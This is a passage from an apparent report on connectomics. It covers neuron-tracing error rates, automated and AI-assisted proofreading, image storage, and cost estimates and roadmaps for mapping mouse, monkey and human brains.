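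Both designs fail most often where the images are poor. When neighbouring slices are misaligned, both software and trained people are more likely to merge two neurons. One group that used flood-filling on a whole fly brain therefore had its program realign each small block before tracing it. Missing slices tend to cause splits. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) looked for possible continuations of a broken axon up to 880 nm (about 22 slices) above or below the break.

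### How to measure accuracy

The simplest measure of tracing accuracy is the number of errors per millimetre of axon or dendrite. At one error per millimetre, the trace of a four-centimetre axon contains 40 errors on average. If the errors occur at random, the chance that the trace has none is about 4 in 10¹⁸.

An axon branches, so a single error rarely ruins all of it. A synapse is assigned to the right neuron as long as the path from the synapse back to the cell body is intact. The table shows how often synapses would be assigned correctly at different error rates.

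| Errors per mm | Errors on a 40 mm axon | Path of 1 mm intact | Path of 10 mm intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 0.005% | practically never |
| 1 | 40 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 99% | 90% |

Software that works fairly well for local circuits can therefore be almost useless for connections between distant regions.

Many papers report the expected run length instead. Suppose you pick a random point on an axon or dendrite. The expected run length is the average length of the correctly traced stretch around that point. If errors divide an axon of total length L into stretches of length ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, then

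expected run length = (ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + …) / L

The lengths are squared because a random point is more likely to fall in a long stretch than in a short one. A 40 mm axon split in the middle has an expected run length of 20 mm. If the split is 1 mm from the end, the expected run length is about 38 mm. Any stretch that the software has merged with another neuron counts as zero.

With 40 splits at random positions, the same axon has an expected run length of nearly 2 mm, although the average piece is about 1 mm long. The size of the sample also limits run length, because a run can't be longer than the stretch of axon inside the block.

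A third measure, variation of information, compares the software's labels with the correct ones voxel by voxel. Its split score is the average number of bits needed to identify a voxel's fragment when its true neuron is known. A neuron cut into two equal halves scores one bit. The merge score is the average number of bits needed to identify a voxel's true neuron when its fragment is known. Because every voxel counts equally, thick dendrites contribute most to the scores, and a program can score well while losing many thin axons.

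### Why merges do more harm

A merge adds false connections and is harder to find than a split. It may leave no obvious sign unless the merged object has two cell bodies or an impossible shape, and many pieces of axon in a sample have no cell body.

Merges also accumulate. If neuron A is merged with B, and B with C, the software treats all three as one cell. Random network theory predicts that once there are more than half as many merges as neurons, a large share of the neurons will fuse into a single object. If each neuron has 38 millimetres of wiring, that threshold is one merge per 76 millimetres. Real merges join neighbours rather than random pairs, so the true threshold will differ, but the estimate shows how few merges a project can tolerate. The risk grows as proofreaders repair splits, because each repair makes an object longer, with more places where it can be wrongly joined to another.

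For this reason, developers usually set their software to join fragments cautiously and accept more splits, as the team that mapped the human cortex sample did.

### What PATHFINDER achieved

PATHFINDER, which Google Research and Janelia released in May 2025, is designed to reduce the drawbacks of that choice by checking the shape of what it joins. It starts with a flood-filling segmentation that breaks neurons into many fragments. It lists possible ways to join them, and a separate network called SHAPE assesses whether each result looks like a real neuron. The program then searches for the combination of joins that produces the most plausible shapes.

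SHAPE's input is a set of 8,192 points on the surface of a piece of axon, within 10 micrometres of a chosen centre. It doesn't use the microscope images directly. Its training data include pieces of correctly traced axons and false pieces made by joining two different axons.

The developers tested PATHFINDER on a volume of mouse cortex in which people had proofread every axon. They report that it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software and made proofreading up to 84 times faster. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the remaining error rate as 0.7947 per millimetre, or one every 1.26 millimetres. At that rate, a typical mouse neuron would have about 30 errors. A one-millimetre path would have a 45 per cent chance of having no errors, and a ten-millimetre path about a 1 in 2,800 chance.

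This is the lowest total the program reached when its developers varied how strict SHAPE was. The total counts a merge and a split equally. Keeping merges very rare would require a stricter setting, which would produce more errors overall.

MoGen is a program that generates artificial pieces of neurons to give SHAPE more examples. It learns to turn a random cloud of points, step by step, into the shape of an axon or dendrite. Rieger and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of SHAPE's false examples with artificial ones, drawn from a pool of 126 million. They left the correct examples alone because a badly generated axon labelled "correct" would train the network to accept malformed shapes. False examples don't carry this risk, since they are still false when badly generated.

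The error rate fell by 4.4 per cent, to 0.7595 per millimetre, mostly because of fewer merges, according to Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*. SHAPE's score for telling real from false shapes rose from 93.9 to 94.6 per cent with one artificial example in ten, but more artificial data didn't help, and the score fell to 93.7 per cent when half the examples were artificial.

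Results may well be worse elsewhere. The images came from ion milling combined with a many-beam microscope, and thin axons are harder to follow in ordinary slices. The developers also trained SHAPE on 1,795 axons from the same volume they used for testing. Januszewski and Rieger say the test axons were kept out of training, while the paper describes a reconstruction of all the axons in the volume. Either way, the result doesn't show how SHAPE would perform in another brain region or another mouse.

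### Would proofreading cost no more than imaging?

Until recently, planners expected proofreading to cost far more than everything else. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, which estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion. If PATHFINDER makes proofreading 84 times faster, proofreading would cost $83–250 million, no more than imaging.

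The comparison depends on whether the 84-fold gain would hold for a whole brain. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. This is evidently the speed of a person correcting its output, because a speed 84 times lower, 800 cubic micrometres per hour, implies about 310,000 person-years for a mouse brain, close to the 300,000 that Rieger and colleagues take as Wellcome's lower estimate. A lower figure of 100,000 person-years also circulates, but the factor of 84 doesn't apply to it. Dividing 300,000 by 84 gives about 3,600 person-years, and the further 4.4 per cent reduction from artificial neurons would save 157 of them.

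These numbers are hard to reconcile with the error rate. At 0.7947 errors per millimetre, 2,300 kilometres of wiring would contain about 1.8 billion errors. To correct them all in 3,600 person-years, people would have to average 14 seconds per error, far faster than any large project has managed.

| Time per correction | Person-years for a mouse brain | Cost at $23,000 per person-year |
|---|---|---|
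| 14 seconds (implied by the 84-fold gain) | about 3,600 | about $83 million |
| 79 seconds (FlyWire) | about 20,000 | about $470 million |
| 4–6 minutes (mouse cortex sample) | 61,000–91,000 | $1.4–2.1 billion |

The cost per person-year comes from dividing Wellcome's lower cost by its lower estimate of labour. It is a low wage by American standards.

Software that takes people straight to each error and suggests a repair may explain the 14 seconds, since people may need only a glance to accept the repair. Some errors may also be small enough for a project to ignore. But the claim that proofreading costs no more than imaging will remain a projection from a small sample until someone proofreads a larger volume this way and records the hours. At the speeds measured so far, proofreading would cost about one and a half to ten times as much as imaging.

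Even 3,600 person-years would be much less work than current proofreading requires. It allows about six minutes for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading just the local part of one mouse neuron's axon takes about 40 hours. Januszewski, who led PATHFINDER's development, and Rieger still describe complete maps of mammalian brains as "far out of reach" and say human checking is the slowest step.

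The published error rate also excludes errors at the cuts between slabs or blocks. If software failed to follow 1 per cent of axons across each cut, blocks a millimetre thick would add only 0.01 errors per millimetre, which is negligible beside 0.76. Slabs 20 micrometres thick, like those of the hemibrain, would add 0.5 and raise the total by about two-thirds. Errors at cuts would probably also take longer to correct, because tissue showing the right path may be missing. As tracing within blocks improves, errors at cuts would make up a larger share of the total, so thick blocks become more attractive.

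### AI models as proofreaders

Several programs already propose or make corrections automatically, so people might not have to make all the remaining ones. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes a program that turns each neuron into a simplified branching diagram, then applies rules about which shapes are biologically plausible to find and undo merges. The program reduces the manual work but, like others of its kind, doesn't eliminate it.

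*Autoproof* estimates how much proofreading work could be saved in the male fly. By ranking suggested repairs, its program could have achieved 90 per cent of the benefit of guided proofreading with 20 per cent of the effort. The developers estimate that the 200,000 attachments it made without review would have taken four person-years by hand, or about 2.4 minutes each.

General AI models, which were never trained on neurons, can do some of the same tasks. Brown and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others on pictures of 3D fragments from the mouse cortex sample and FlyWire, with each fragment shown from three angles.

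One task was to classify each fragment, for example as a neuron with one cell body, several neurons merged together, or a lone nucleus. Labels from trained students served as the correct answers. The best model on the mouse data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 82 per cent, with each category weighted equally. On the fly data, the best of these models scored only 53 per cent, slightly below a small image network trained for the task.

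In another task, the models had to repair a split, and the correct answers came from edits by human proofreaders. When the models had to accept or reject a single possible continuation, they did better than chance but much worse than trained students. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly every join, while OpenAI's o4-mini rejected many correct ones. The models did better when they could compare two candidates, and o4-mini then chose correctly 83 per cent of the time in the fly and 79 per cent in the mouse. Most models struggled to detect merges.

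These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The test is easier than real proofreading because someone has already located the possible error and about half of the proposed repairs are correct. In practice, most pairs of neighbouring fragments belong to different neurons. If 100 of 1,000 proposed joins were right, a program that judged 80 per cent of both good and bad proposals correctly would accept 80 correct joins and 180 wrong ones, so most of its repairs would create new merge errors.

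A program trained on proofreading does better. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data, compared with about 2,000 in the earlier test. They used these decisions to train a single network that combines the shape of the fragments with the original electron microscope images and handles both splits and merges.

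According to a summary of *ConnectomeBench2* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, the network has human-level accuracy across several species and is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Good calibration could be as valuable as accuracy, because a project could apply high-confidence repairs automatically and have people check only the doubtful ones.

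Human-level accuracy on single decisions doesn't guarantee a correctly traced neuron. If a program made the right decision 95 per cent of the time, and a neuron needed 30 decisions, only about one neuron in five would be free of mistakes. Human proofreaders face the same problem and reduce it by rechecking the whole neuron afterwards. A convincing test would have software proofread complete neurons in tissue not used in its development, and then count both the errors it missed and those it introduced.

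### Storing and compressing the images

Imaging a mouse brain would also produce more data than most organisations can afford to keep. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Schons cites Wellcome's estimate of about 500 petabytes, half the exabyte that other planners expect.

If storage cost two cents per gigabyte per month, 500 petabytes would cost $120 million a year, and the $1 billion would last about eight years. Magnetic tape would cost less but is slower, and the software needs rapid access to the images while it segments them.

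The map itself would take up less than a fifty-thousandth of the space the images need. At the density of the mouse cortex sample, a whole mouse brain would have about 280 billion synapses. Recording the position of each one and the two neurons it joins takes about 28 bytes, so the full list would fill roughly 8 terabytes. A project has to decide what to keep between the full images and this list.

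Lossless compression allows the original to be recovered exactly, but it doesn't shrink microscope images much because they contain random noise. Lossy compression discards detail and can make the files much smaller. A neural network can learn to encode an image of a patch of tissue as a few numbers, from which another network reconstructs the image.

Compression by a factor of 128 would shrink 500 petabytes to about 4. If each voxel originally takes eight bits, the compressed file would have one bit for every 16 voxels. The redrawn image might look convincing and still be wrong in places. The network might draw a clear membrane where the original was faint, because clear membranes were common in its training data, or it might leave out a narrow spine neck. Gap junctions would be especially easy to lose. A fair test would therefore compare segmentations and detected synapses before and after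 compression, as well as the appearance of the images, particularly in badly stained or damaged tissue.

Payne proposes to process images as they arrive and convert them into a more compact form. To process 500 petabytes in five years, the system would have to handle about 3 gigabytes per second. It would have to work reliably from the start, because any mistake in alignment or compression would become permanent once the originals were deleted.

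Keeping the original images also lets later groups apply better software to them, as FlyWire's makers did with the 2018 images of the fly brain. Human proofreaders also go back to the images when a fragment's shape leaves them in doubt.

A compromise would be to keep full-quality images of difficult places, such as cuts, folds and areas where the automatic tracing was uncertain, and compress the rest heavily. The choice of microscope also matters, because slices on tape or a wafer can be stored and imaged again if the data prove inadequate, which is impossible after ion milling.

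## Cost models and roadmaps for a whole mouse brain

Published estimates for a first mouse connectome range from $17 million to about $22 billion. Most of the difference comes from how much time each estimate assumes people would spend correcting each neuron.

### The cost as a sum

A rough model adds three costs:

total cost = (V × p) + (N × h × w) + D

The first term is the cost of imaging, which is the brain's volume V multiplied by p, the price of preparing and imaging a cubic millimetre. The second is the cost of proofreading N neurons, each needing h hours of correction at an hourly cost of w. D is the cost of computing and storage.

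A mouse brain has about 500 cubic millimetres of tissue and 70 million neurons. At $35 an hour, one extra minute of proofreading per neuron adds $41 million. These costs also affect one another. Better images cost more but leave fewer errors to correct, and slow proofreading means paying for storage for longer.

### What imaging would cost

*Conneconomics*, a 2014 preprint led by Adam Marblestone, estimated that imaging a mouse brain with multi-beam electron microscopes could cost less than $100 million, or $200,000 per cubic millimetre. Marblestone and his colleagues expected image analysis to be the limiting factor in the total cost, but they could not price it reliably because the software might improve dramatically.

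In 2020 Abbott and colleagues expected a whole mouse project to cost "hundreds of millions of dollars", but they gave no breakdown. That budget would pay for little human proofreading. If the project cost $500 million and half went on proofreading at $35 an hour, it would pay for about six minutes per neuron.

Microscope prices make the imaging estimates plausible. Collins and colleagues price a tape-fed transmission microscope at $250,000 and a 61-beam scanning microscope at about $4 million. At the speeds measured so far, a five-year project would need 145 to 250 of the transmission microscopes, costing $36–63 million, or about 85 of the scanning microscopes, costing $340 million. About 40 beam-deflection microscopes at $500,000 each would cost $20 million, but their long-term speed is a projection. These sums exclude staff, repairs, buildings, staining and cutting.

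### The Wellcome estimate

The most detailed public estimate comes from Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* (2023), a report on mapping a mouse brain by electron microscopy. The table combines costs from Schons and Payne, who both cite Wellcome. The last column divides each cost by the brain's volume or its number of neurons.

| Step | Duration | Cost | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $200–300 million | $400,000–600,000 per mm³ |
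| Aligning and segmenting the images | 2 years | $800 million | about $11 per neuron |
| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion | $100–300 per neuron |

Payne also gives an annual proofreading cost of $2 billion. Over 7 to 15 years that would come to $14–30 billion, which doesn't match the total. Payne's statement that proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost is true only at the top of the range. At the bottom, its share is about 86 per cent.

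Wellcome estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology, which is 200 million hours, or 2.9 hours per neuron. If this corresponds to the lower cost of $7 billion, a proofreader costs $35 an hour, or $70,000 a year.

The upper cost of $21 billion would then require either a much higher wage or 300,000 person-years of work. More work seems more likely, because Rieger and colleagues attribute the 300,000 figure to Wellcome, although they treat it as the lower estimate. At a constant wage, proofreading would take 2.9 to 8.6 hours per neuron.

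If each proofreader cost $70,000 a year instead of $23,000, correcting the errors that PATHFINDER leaves would cost about three times as much. The total would be about $250 million at 14 seconds per correction, $1.4 billion at FlyWire's 79 seconds, and $4.3–6.4 billion at the four to six minutes measured in mouse cortex.

Wellcome's estimate covers one brain. Its report also recommends mapping many smaller blocks of mouse brain, at additional cost, with recordings of neural activity or molecular labels to make the whole-brain map more useful.

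### Is three hours per neuron enough?

Other measurements and estimates give very different times per neuron. The table multiplies each by 70 million neurons and $35 an hour.

| Basis | Hours per neuron | Proofreading a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, time per fly neuron | 0.5 | $1.2 billion |
| Wellcome | 2.9–8.6 | $7–21 billion |
| Human cortex sample | 3.5 | $8.6 billion |
| FlyWire's labour, scaled by cable length | 15 | $36 billion |
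| Truckenbrodt | 30 | $74 billion |
| Local axon of a mouse cortical neuron | 40 | $98 billion |

The figure for human cortex, more than 3.5 hours of expert work per neuron, comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It is weak support for Wellcome because the sample is only 0.17 millimetres thick and cuts off most axons. It also implies fast work, since 761 corrections per neuron in 3.5 hours allows about 17 seconds for each correction.

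Truckenbrodt, who was on E11 Bio's team in 2024, says each neuron currently costs £1,000 and takes 30 hours of manual work. Schons puts the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at $1,000, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain.

These higher figures may not apply to the average mouse neuron. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2006), the source of the 70 million total, counted about 42 million neurons in the cerebellum, though other counts differ. Most of these are granule cells, which have small cell bodies and few dendrites. If the cerebellar neurons needed no correction, Wellcome's 200 million hours would leave about 7 hours for each of the other 28 million. But granule cells have thin axons several millimetres long, so correcting them would take some time. Wellcome's lower estimate is therefore possible, but only if cerebellar neurons are quick to correct and the others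 take close to the lowest estimates for axons in mouse cortex.

### The cost-per-neuron chart

Zanichelli and colleagues plot the cost of reconstructing a neuron over the past 40 years, in 2025 dollars. Their estimates include preparing and slicing the tissue, imaging it, and tracing and proofreading the neurons. The cost falls from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

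These are best estimates, partly from interviews, and are hard to check more than roughly. At $16,500 per neuron, the 302-neuron worm map would have cost about $5 million. At $100 per neuron, mapping 100,000 zebrafish neurons would cost $10 million. Schons says a zebrafish project that combines wiring with activity recordings has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and its proofreading is unfinished.

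For small animals, proofreading may be a minor part of the cost. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* puts FlyWire's proofreading at 33 person-years. At $70,000 per person-year, that is $2.3 million, or $17 per neuron. Schons gives a full cost of about $100 per neuron for small animals such as flies, so proofreading would be about one-sixth of the total.

A dashed line on the chart marks the cost per neuron at which a mouse connectome would cost $1 billion. With 70 million neurons, this is $14 each, which Schons rounds to $10. The line represents a budget that might make a project viable, not an estimate of the actual cost. The chart's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), describes a trend towards about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost $70 million.

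A trend line through worms, flies and fish is a poor guide to the mouse, however, because mouse neurons are much longer. A fly neuron averages about one millimetre of cable and a mouse cortical neuron about 38, so a sevenfold reduction in cost per neuron, from $100 to $14, would require a roughly 250-fold reduction per millimetre, from about $93 to 38 cents. If cost depended on tissue volume instead, the reduction would be about 150-fold, because the mouse has about 21 times as much brain volume per neuron as the fly.

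The same summary lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing at least $100 million and a map of 10 cubic millimetres among those costing at least $10 million. These are broad categories, but scaling the $10 million figure by volume would give $500 million for a whole mouse brain.

### Roadmaps based on light microscopy

The lowest cost estimates are for methods that use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes, and protein barcodes to reduce or remove human correction. In 2023 Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory worked with E11 Bio on PRISM, published a blog post describing a path to a $10 million mouse connectome, with the condition "if it eliminates proofreading" in its title.

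*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites what appears to be the same estimate, $7 million for each brain after an initial $10 million for equipment, so the first brain would cost $17 million. Spending the whole $7 million on correction would pay for only ten seconds per neuron.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that, with five lasers and cameras, three rounds of imaging could distinguish 125 tags, reducing the cost of image acquisition another 20-fold. A cubic centimetre, twice the volume of a mouse brain, might then cost less than $1 million. The PRISM pilot, however, needed 12 rounds for far fewer tags. The projection also depends on cheaper segmentation and on processing the images as they arrive.

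Microscope prices support the claim that light microscopy can be cheap. At LICONN's measured speed, one microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would therefore take 77 microscopes. The post puts the price at a few hundred thousand dollars each, and at $300,000 the total would be $23 million. Repeated rounds of barcode imaging would raise this cost, while faster light-sheet microscopes could lower it a great deal if their resolution were high enough.

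#### E11 Bio's hundredfold reduction

Payne's 2024 roadmap for E11 Bio aims to make a mouse connectome at least 100 times cheaper. A hundredfold reduction would bring Wellcome's total, which Balwit rounds to $10 billion, down to $100 million. Schons gives the same figure for a five-year project using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER.

The roadmap's separate claims show how much depends on proofreading. Payne expects imaging to cost $30 million, a tenth as much as with electron microscopes. More efficient software would cut segmentation costs by a factor of 10 to 100, to $8–80 million. Imaging and segmentation would then cost $38–110 million together.

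The higher computing cost would put a $100 million project over budget before any proofreading, while the lower one would leave $62 million. To fit within that $62 million, proofreading would have to become at least 110 times cheaper than Wellcome's lower estimate, or about 340 times cheaper than the upper one. Even with the eightfold reduction in labour measured in the PRISM pilot, proofreading would still cost $0.9–2.6 billion.

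#### Thirty million dollars a brain

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (Marblestone and Payne, 2025) proposes mapping five mammalian brains for $150 million. Of this, $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and storage equipment, and $100 million would cover staff, supplies, computing and data maintenance over five years. The average is $30 million per brain, including a fifth of the equipment cost.

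The five animals would be a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. A tree shrew's brain is several times as large as a mouse's, so the average cost only approximates the cost of a mouse brain.

The operating budget would be $20 million per brain. If half of that paid for proofreading at $35 an hour, proofreaders would have about 15 seconds per neuron, roughly 1/700 of Wellcome's 2.9 hours. Marblestone and Payne promise a "fully segmented" mouse connectome, which may tolerate more errors than a fully proofread one. They also say conventional proofreading takes "hundreds of person years", whereas Wellcome expects about 100,000. Hundreds of person-years would cost only tens of millions of dollars, too little to explain why earlier estimates ran to billions.

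Storage is another tight constraint. At LICONN's voxel size and one byte per voxel, images of one mouse brain would take up about 200 petabytes. Storing them in the cloud for two years, at two cents per gigabyte per month, would cost $96 million, nearly the entire operating budget for all five brains. The project would have to compress or discard most of its images soon after taking them, or store them much more cheaply. The published budget also lists no reserve for a brain that is damaged partway through.

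### What happens when correction gets faster

The next table starts from Wellcome's proofreading costs and divides the correction time by 10, 100 and 1,000. The third column adds Wellcome's $1.1 billion for imaging and segmentation, based on its upper imaging cost. The fourth column instead adds the $38–110 million implied by E11 Bio's roadmap. Neither total includes long-term storage.

| Correction time per neuron | Proofreading | Total with Wellcome's other costs | Total with E11 Bio's other costs |
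|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9–8.6 hours | $7–21 billion | $8.1–22.1 billion | $7.0–21.1 billion |
| 17–51 minutes (10 times less) | $0.7–2.1 billion | $1.8–3.2 billion | $0.7–2.2 billion |
| 1.7–5.1 minutes (100 times less) | $70–210 million | $1.2–1.3 billion | $110–320 million |
| 10–31 seconds (1,000 times less) | $7–21 million | $1.1 billion | $45–130 million |

The first tenfold reduction in proofreading saves $6–19 billion with either set of costs. Savings from further reductions depend on the other costs. With Wellcome's figures, aligning and segmenting the images costs slightly more than proofreading at the lower end of the range after a tenfold reduction. After a hundredfold reduction, computing is by far the largest cost, and further gains in proofreading save little. With E11 Bio's cheaper imaging and computing, proofreading is still the largest cost after a tenfold reduction, and usually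 after a hundredfold one.

The total can therefore approach $100 million only if all three costs fall. Removing people from the process would not be enough if segmentation still cost $800 million, nor would cheap light microscopes if each neuron still needed 17 minutes of human attention.

Tests so far support some of the required cost reduction. If the fivefold saving that *Autoproof* estimates for the fly applied to a mouse, proofreading would cost $1.4–4.2 billion and the map would be somewhat less complete. If PATHFINDER's claimed 84-fold gain held and the other costs matched Wellcome's estimates, the whole project would still cost about $1.2–1.4 billion.

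PATHFINDER and barcodes probably prevent many of the same errors, so their combined gain would be smaller than the factor of about 670 found by multiplying PATHFINDER's gain by the eightfold gain from barcodes. An easy ambiguity that both can resolve counts only once, and both may fail on hard cases such as damaged tissue.

Faster proofreading would also reduce storage costs. Suppose a project fills 500 petabytes of cloud storage steadily over five years, at two cents per gigabyte per month, for a total of about $300 million. Keeping the full set for another 7 to 15 years of proofreading would add $840 million to $1.8 billion. If proofreading took one year, it would add $120 million. Slow proofreading therefore costs more than the wages alone, unless the project can compress the images safely.

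### Why later brains might be cheaper

Some estimates give the marginal cost, which is the cost of mapping one more brain after a project has bought its equipment and developed its methods. Abbott and colleagues expect later mouse connectomes to be "vastly less expensive" than the first. Schons puts the first in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each later one in the tens of millions, assuming software does nearly all the proofreading. Payne also estimates tens of millions for each later one, or perhaps as little as $10 million.

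That assumption is essential, because human correction is a recurring cost. Wellcome's plan calls for 20 electron microscopes. If each cost $4 million, reusing them would save $80 million on a second brain, or at most 1 per cent of a total of $8–22 billion. Later brains would cost much less than the first only if equipment and development made up most of the first brain's cost.

The first mouse brain could still make later ones cheaper by providing training data. Each correction gives software an example of an error and its repair, and *Autoproof* was trained on such examples to correct the fly connectome. A finished mouse brain would add long axons and difficult regions missing from today's training data. Because no one has finished a first brain, how much labour this would save on a second is unknown.

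### Who made the estimates

Most of the low estimates come from people who would run such a project or whose methods it would use. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation that set up E11 Bio, and Payne leads E11 Bio. They know the instruments and prices first-hand, but they also have reason to present the project as affordable. Payne's comparison is also more favourable because it uses a high estimate for electron microscopy, although that estimate came from Wellcome.

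| Estimate | Cost of a mouse brain | Connection to a possible project | Main step not yet shown at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conneconomics*, 2014 | under $100 million, imaging only | Lead author later co-founded Convergent Research | Imaging a whole brain without serious losses |
| Abbott and colleagues, 2020 | hundreds of millions | Several authors' institutions are now mapping 10 mm³ blocks | Lossless cutting and nearly automatic tracing |
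| Wellcome, 2023 | $8–22 billion | Research funder, drawing on experts in the field | Cutting and imaging a whole brain |
| Rodriques, 2023 | about $10 million | His laboratory helped develop PRISM | Tracing without human correction |
| Payne, 2024 | about $100 million | Leads E11 Bio | Barcodes in nearly every neuron |
| Marblestone and Payne, 2025 | about $30 million on average | Would use E11 Bio's methods | Mapping five brains on one production line |
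| Schons, 2026 | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | Interviewed many people in the field | Combining expansion, barcodes and automatic tracing |

Wellcome has less direct interest in a low price, but its report also relies on the opinions of leading researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise relied on expert opinion for their estimates, consulting Payne, Marblestone and Google's Viren Jain, among others. The estimates are therefore less independent of one another than they may appear.

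Jain is also an author of the 2020 call for a mouse project. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) write that many laboratories are still trying to devise an approach to mapping a whole mouse brain, and that the work will require far more automation and computing. Because the method is unsettled, any precise price is doubtful.

A much smaller project could settle most of the disagreement. Marblestone and Payne plan to release images of about 10 cubic millimetres in their first year, a volume that would contain about 1.2 million neurons at the density of mouse cortex. Proofreading all of them would take about 1,700 person-years and cost $120 million at Wellcome's 2.9 hours per neuron, or two and a half person-years and $175,000 at 15 seconds per neuron. Proofreading a random sample of a few hundred neurons, including their long axons and any crossings between cut pieces, would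 be enough to tell which estimate of proofreading time is closer.

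## Monkey and human brains

A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, and a mouse brain has about 12,500 times the volume of a fly brain. Going from mouse to human would still add far more cost than going from fly to mouse, because mapping a mouse brain is already expensive. Some of the methods that make the cheapest mouse plans look affordable also can't be used with human donors. Existing maps of monkey and human brains show either long connections between regions or the synapses in tiny samples.

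### Maps of regions and long axons

Most work on monkeys relies on tracers, substances that neurons take up at an injection site and carry along their axons. The Stem Cell and Brain Research Institute in Lyon uses them to map the macaque brain. Cortex Mag's *Cartographier le cerveau des animaux* (September 2026) presents this work as a step towards a human connectome. In people, ethics rule out the molecular methods that reveal how individual neurons connect.

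Japan's Brain/MINDS programme is mapping the brain of the marmoset, a small monkey, and Chinese researchers lead an international plan for mesoscale maps of primate brains. Neither project aims to record every synapse.

In September 2023 the Allen Institute announced a macaque project that replaces tracers with RNA barcodes. Researchers use a virus to make each infected neuron produce its own random RNA sequence, or barcode, which spreads along the axon. In one version, BARseq, they read the barcodes in place in slices of tissue. In another, BRICseq, they cut the brain into small pieces and sequence the RNA in each. If the same barcode appears in two places, they can infer that the same neuron reaches both.

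These barcodes are 15 to 30 letters long. Thirty letters allow about 10¹⁸ codes. If all were equally likely, only about 18 pairs of neurons among the macaque's 6.4 billion would share a code. The protein barcodes tested in mice are much less distinctive.

Xiaoyin Chen, who works on the project, expects it to reduce the time needed to map a macaque brain from 100 years to a few years. But the project aims to map the long-range connections of hundreds of thousands of neurons, less than 0.02 per cent of the total. It will show where their axons go, but usually not which cells they form synapses with. Zanichelli and colleagues report that similar methods can follow more than 100,000 neurons in one experiment, but can identify connections between individual neurons among only a few hundred, because it is hard to get barcodes to synapses and read them there.

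The largest effort on the human brain uses X-rays. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons in the Asia-Pacific region, plans to image an entire human brain in sections 2 to 3 millimetres thick. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, a single beamline would take a little over two years to image a human brain. The next phase aims for 12 cubic millimetres per minute, which would reduce this to about ten weeks.

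SYNAPSE's resolution is 300 nm, about ten times too coarse to trace the thinnest axons, and its published plans do not include mapping synapses. One theoretical proposal is to expand the tissue 15-fold in each dimension before imaging, so that 300 nm in the gel would correspond to 20 nm in the original brain. This would increase the volume 3,375-fold, and ten beamlines would need about 64 years to image it even at the faster speed.

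### Samples at synaptic resolution

The human cortex sample H01 is about a millionth of a human brain, and the published monkey samples are much smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues list two studies that include macaques. Wildenberg's group imaged an area of macaque cortex 0.8 by 2.4 millimetres, but only 40 nm deep, the thickness of one slice. Loomba's group imaged blocks of macaque and human cortex of about 0.004 cubic millimetres each. A macaque brain would contain 27 million blocks of that size. The group also imaged a thin sheet of human cortex, about 0.1 cubic millimetres, that spans all the layers.

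These samples are too small to follow axons between regions, but they can help planners estimate what a whole brain contains. The results for synapses per neuron do not yet agree. Wildenberg's group found that primate neurons receive two to five times fewer synapses than mouse neurons, but H01 has about twice as many synapses per neuron as the mouse cortex sample. Both results could be right, because the species, brain areas and counting methods all differ.

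Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers know little about how many synapses neurons have in different areas of the human brain, or what share of their connections are local. They suggest taking tiny samples from many areas and many people. This would cost little compared with mapping a whole brain, and would show how reliable estimates based on one piece of temporal cortex are.

### What grows in proportion

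Imaging, data and storage all grow with brain volume. The table scales up the figures for a mouse brain and gives the number of microscopes needed to complete the imaging in ten years.

| | Mouse | Marmoset | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (mm³) | 500 | 5,800 | 104,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Volume relative to mouse | 1 | 12 | 208 | 2,400 |
| Neurons | 70 million | 640 million | 6.4 billion | 86 billion |
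| Images at 10 nm (exabytes) | 1 | 11.6 | 208 | 2,400 |
| Hard disks for one copy, at $11 per terabyte | $11 million | $128 million | $2.3 billion | $26 billion |
| Beam-deflection electron microscopes | 20 | 235 | 4,200 | 49,000 |
| Light-sheet microscopes, 16-fold expansion | 1 | 11 | 190 | 2,200 |
| Cost at $1 per neuron | $70 million | $640 million | $6.4 billion | $86 billion |
| Cost at the same price per mm³ | $70 million | $810 million | $15 billion | $168 billion |

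The light-sheet row assumes a single round of imaging and a recording speed that no one is known to have reached in tissue expanded this much. The disk price is a 2023 figure from Collins and colleagues.

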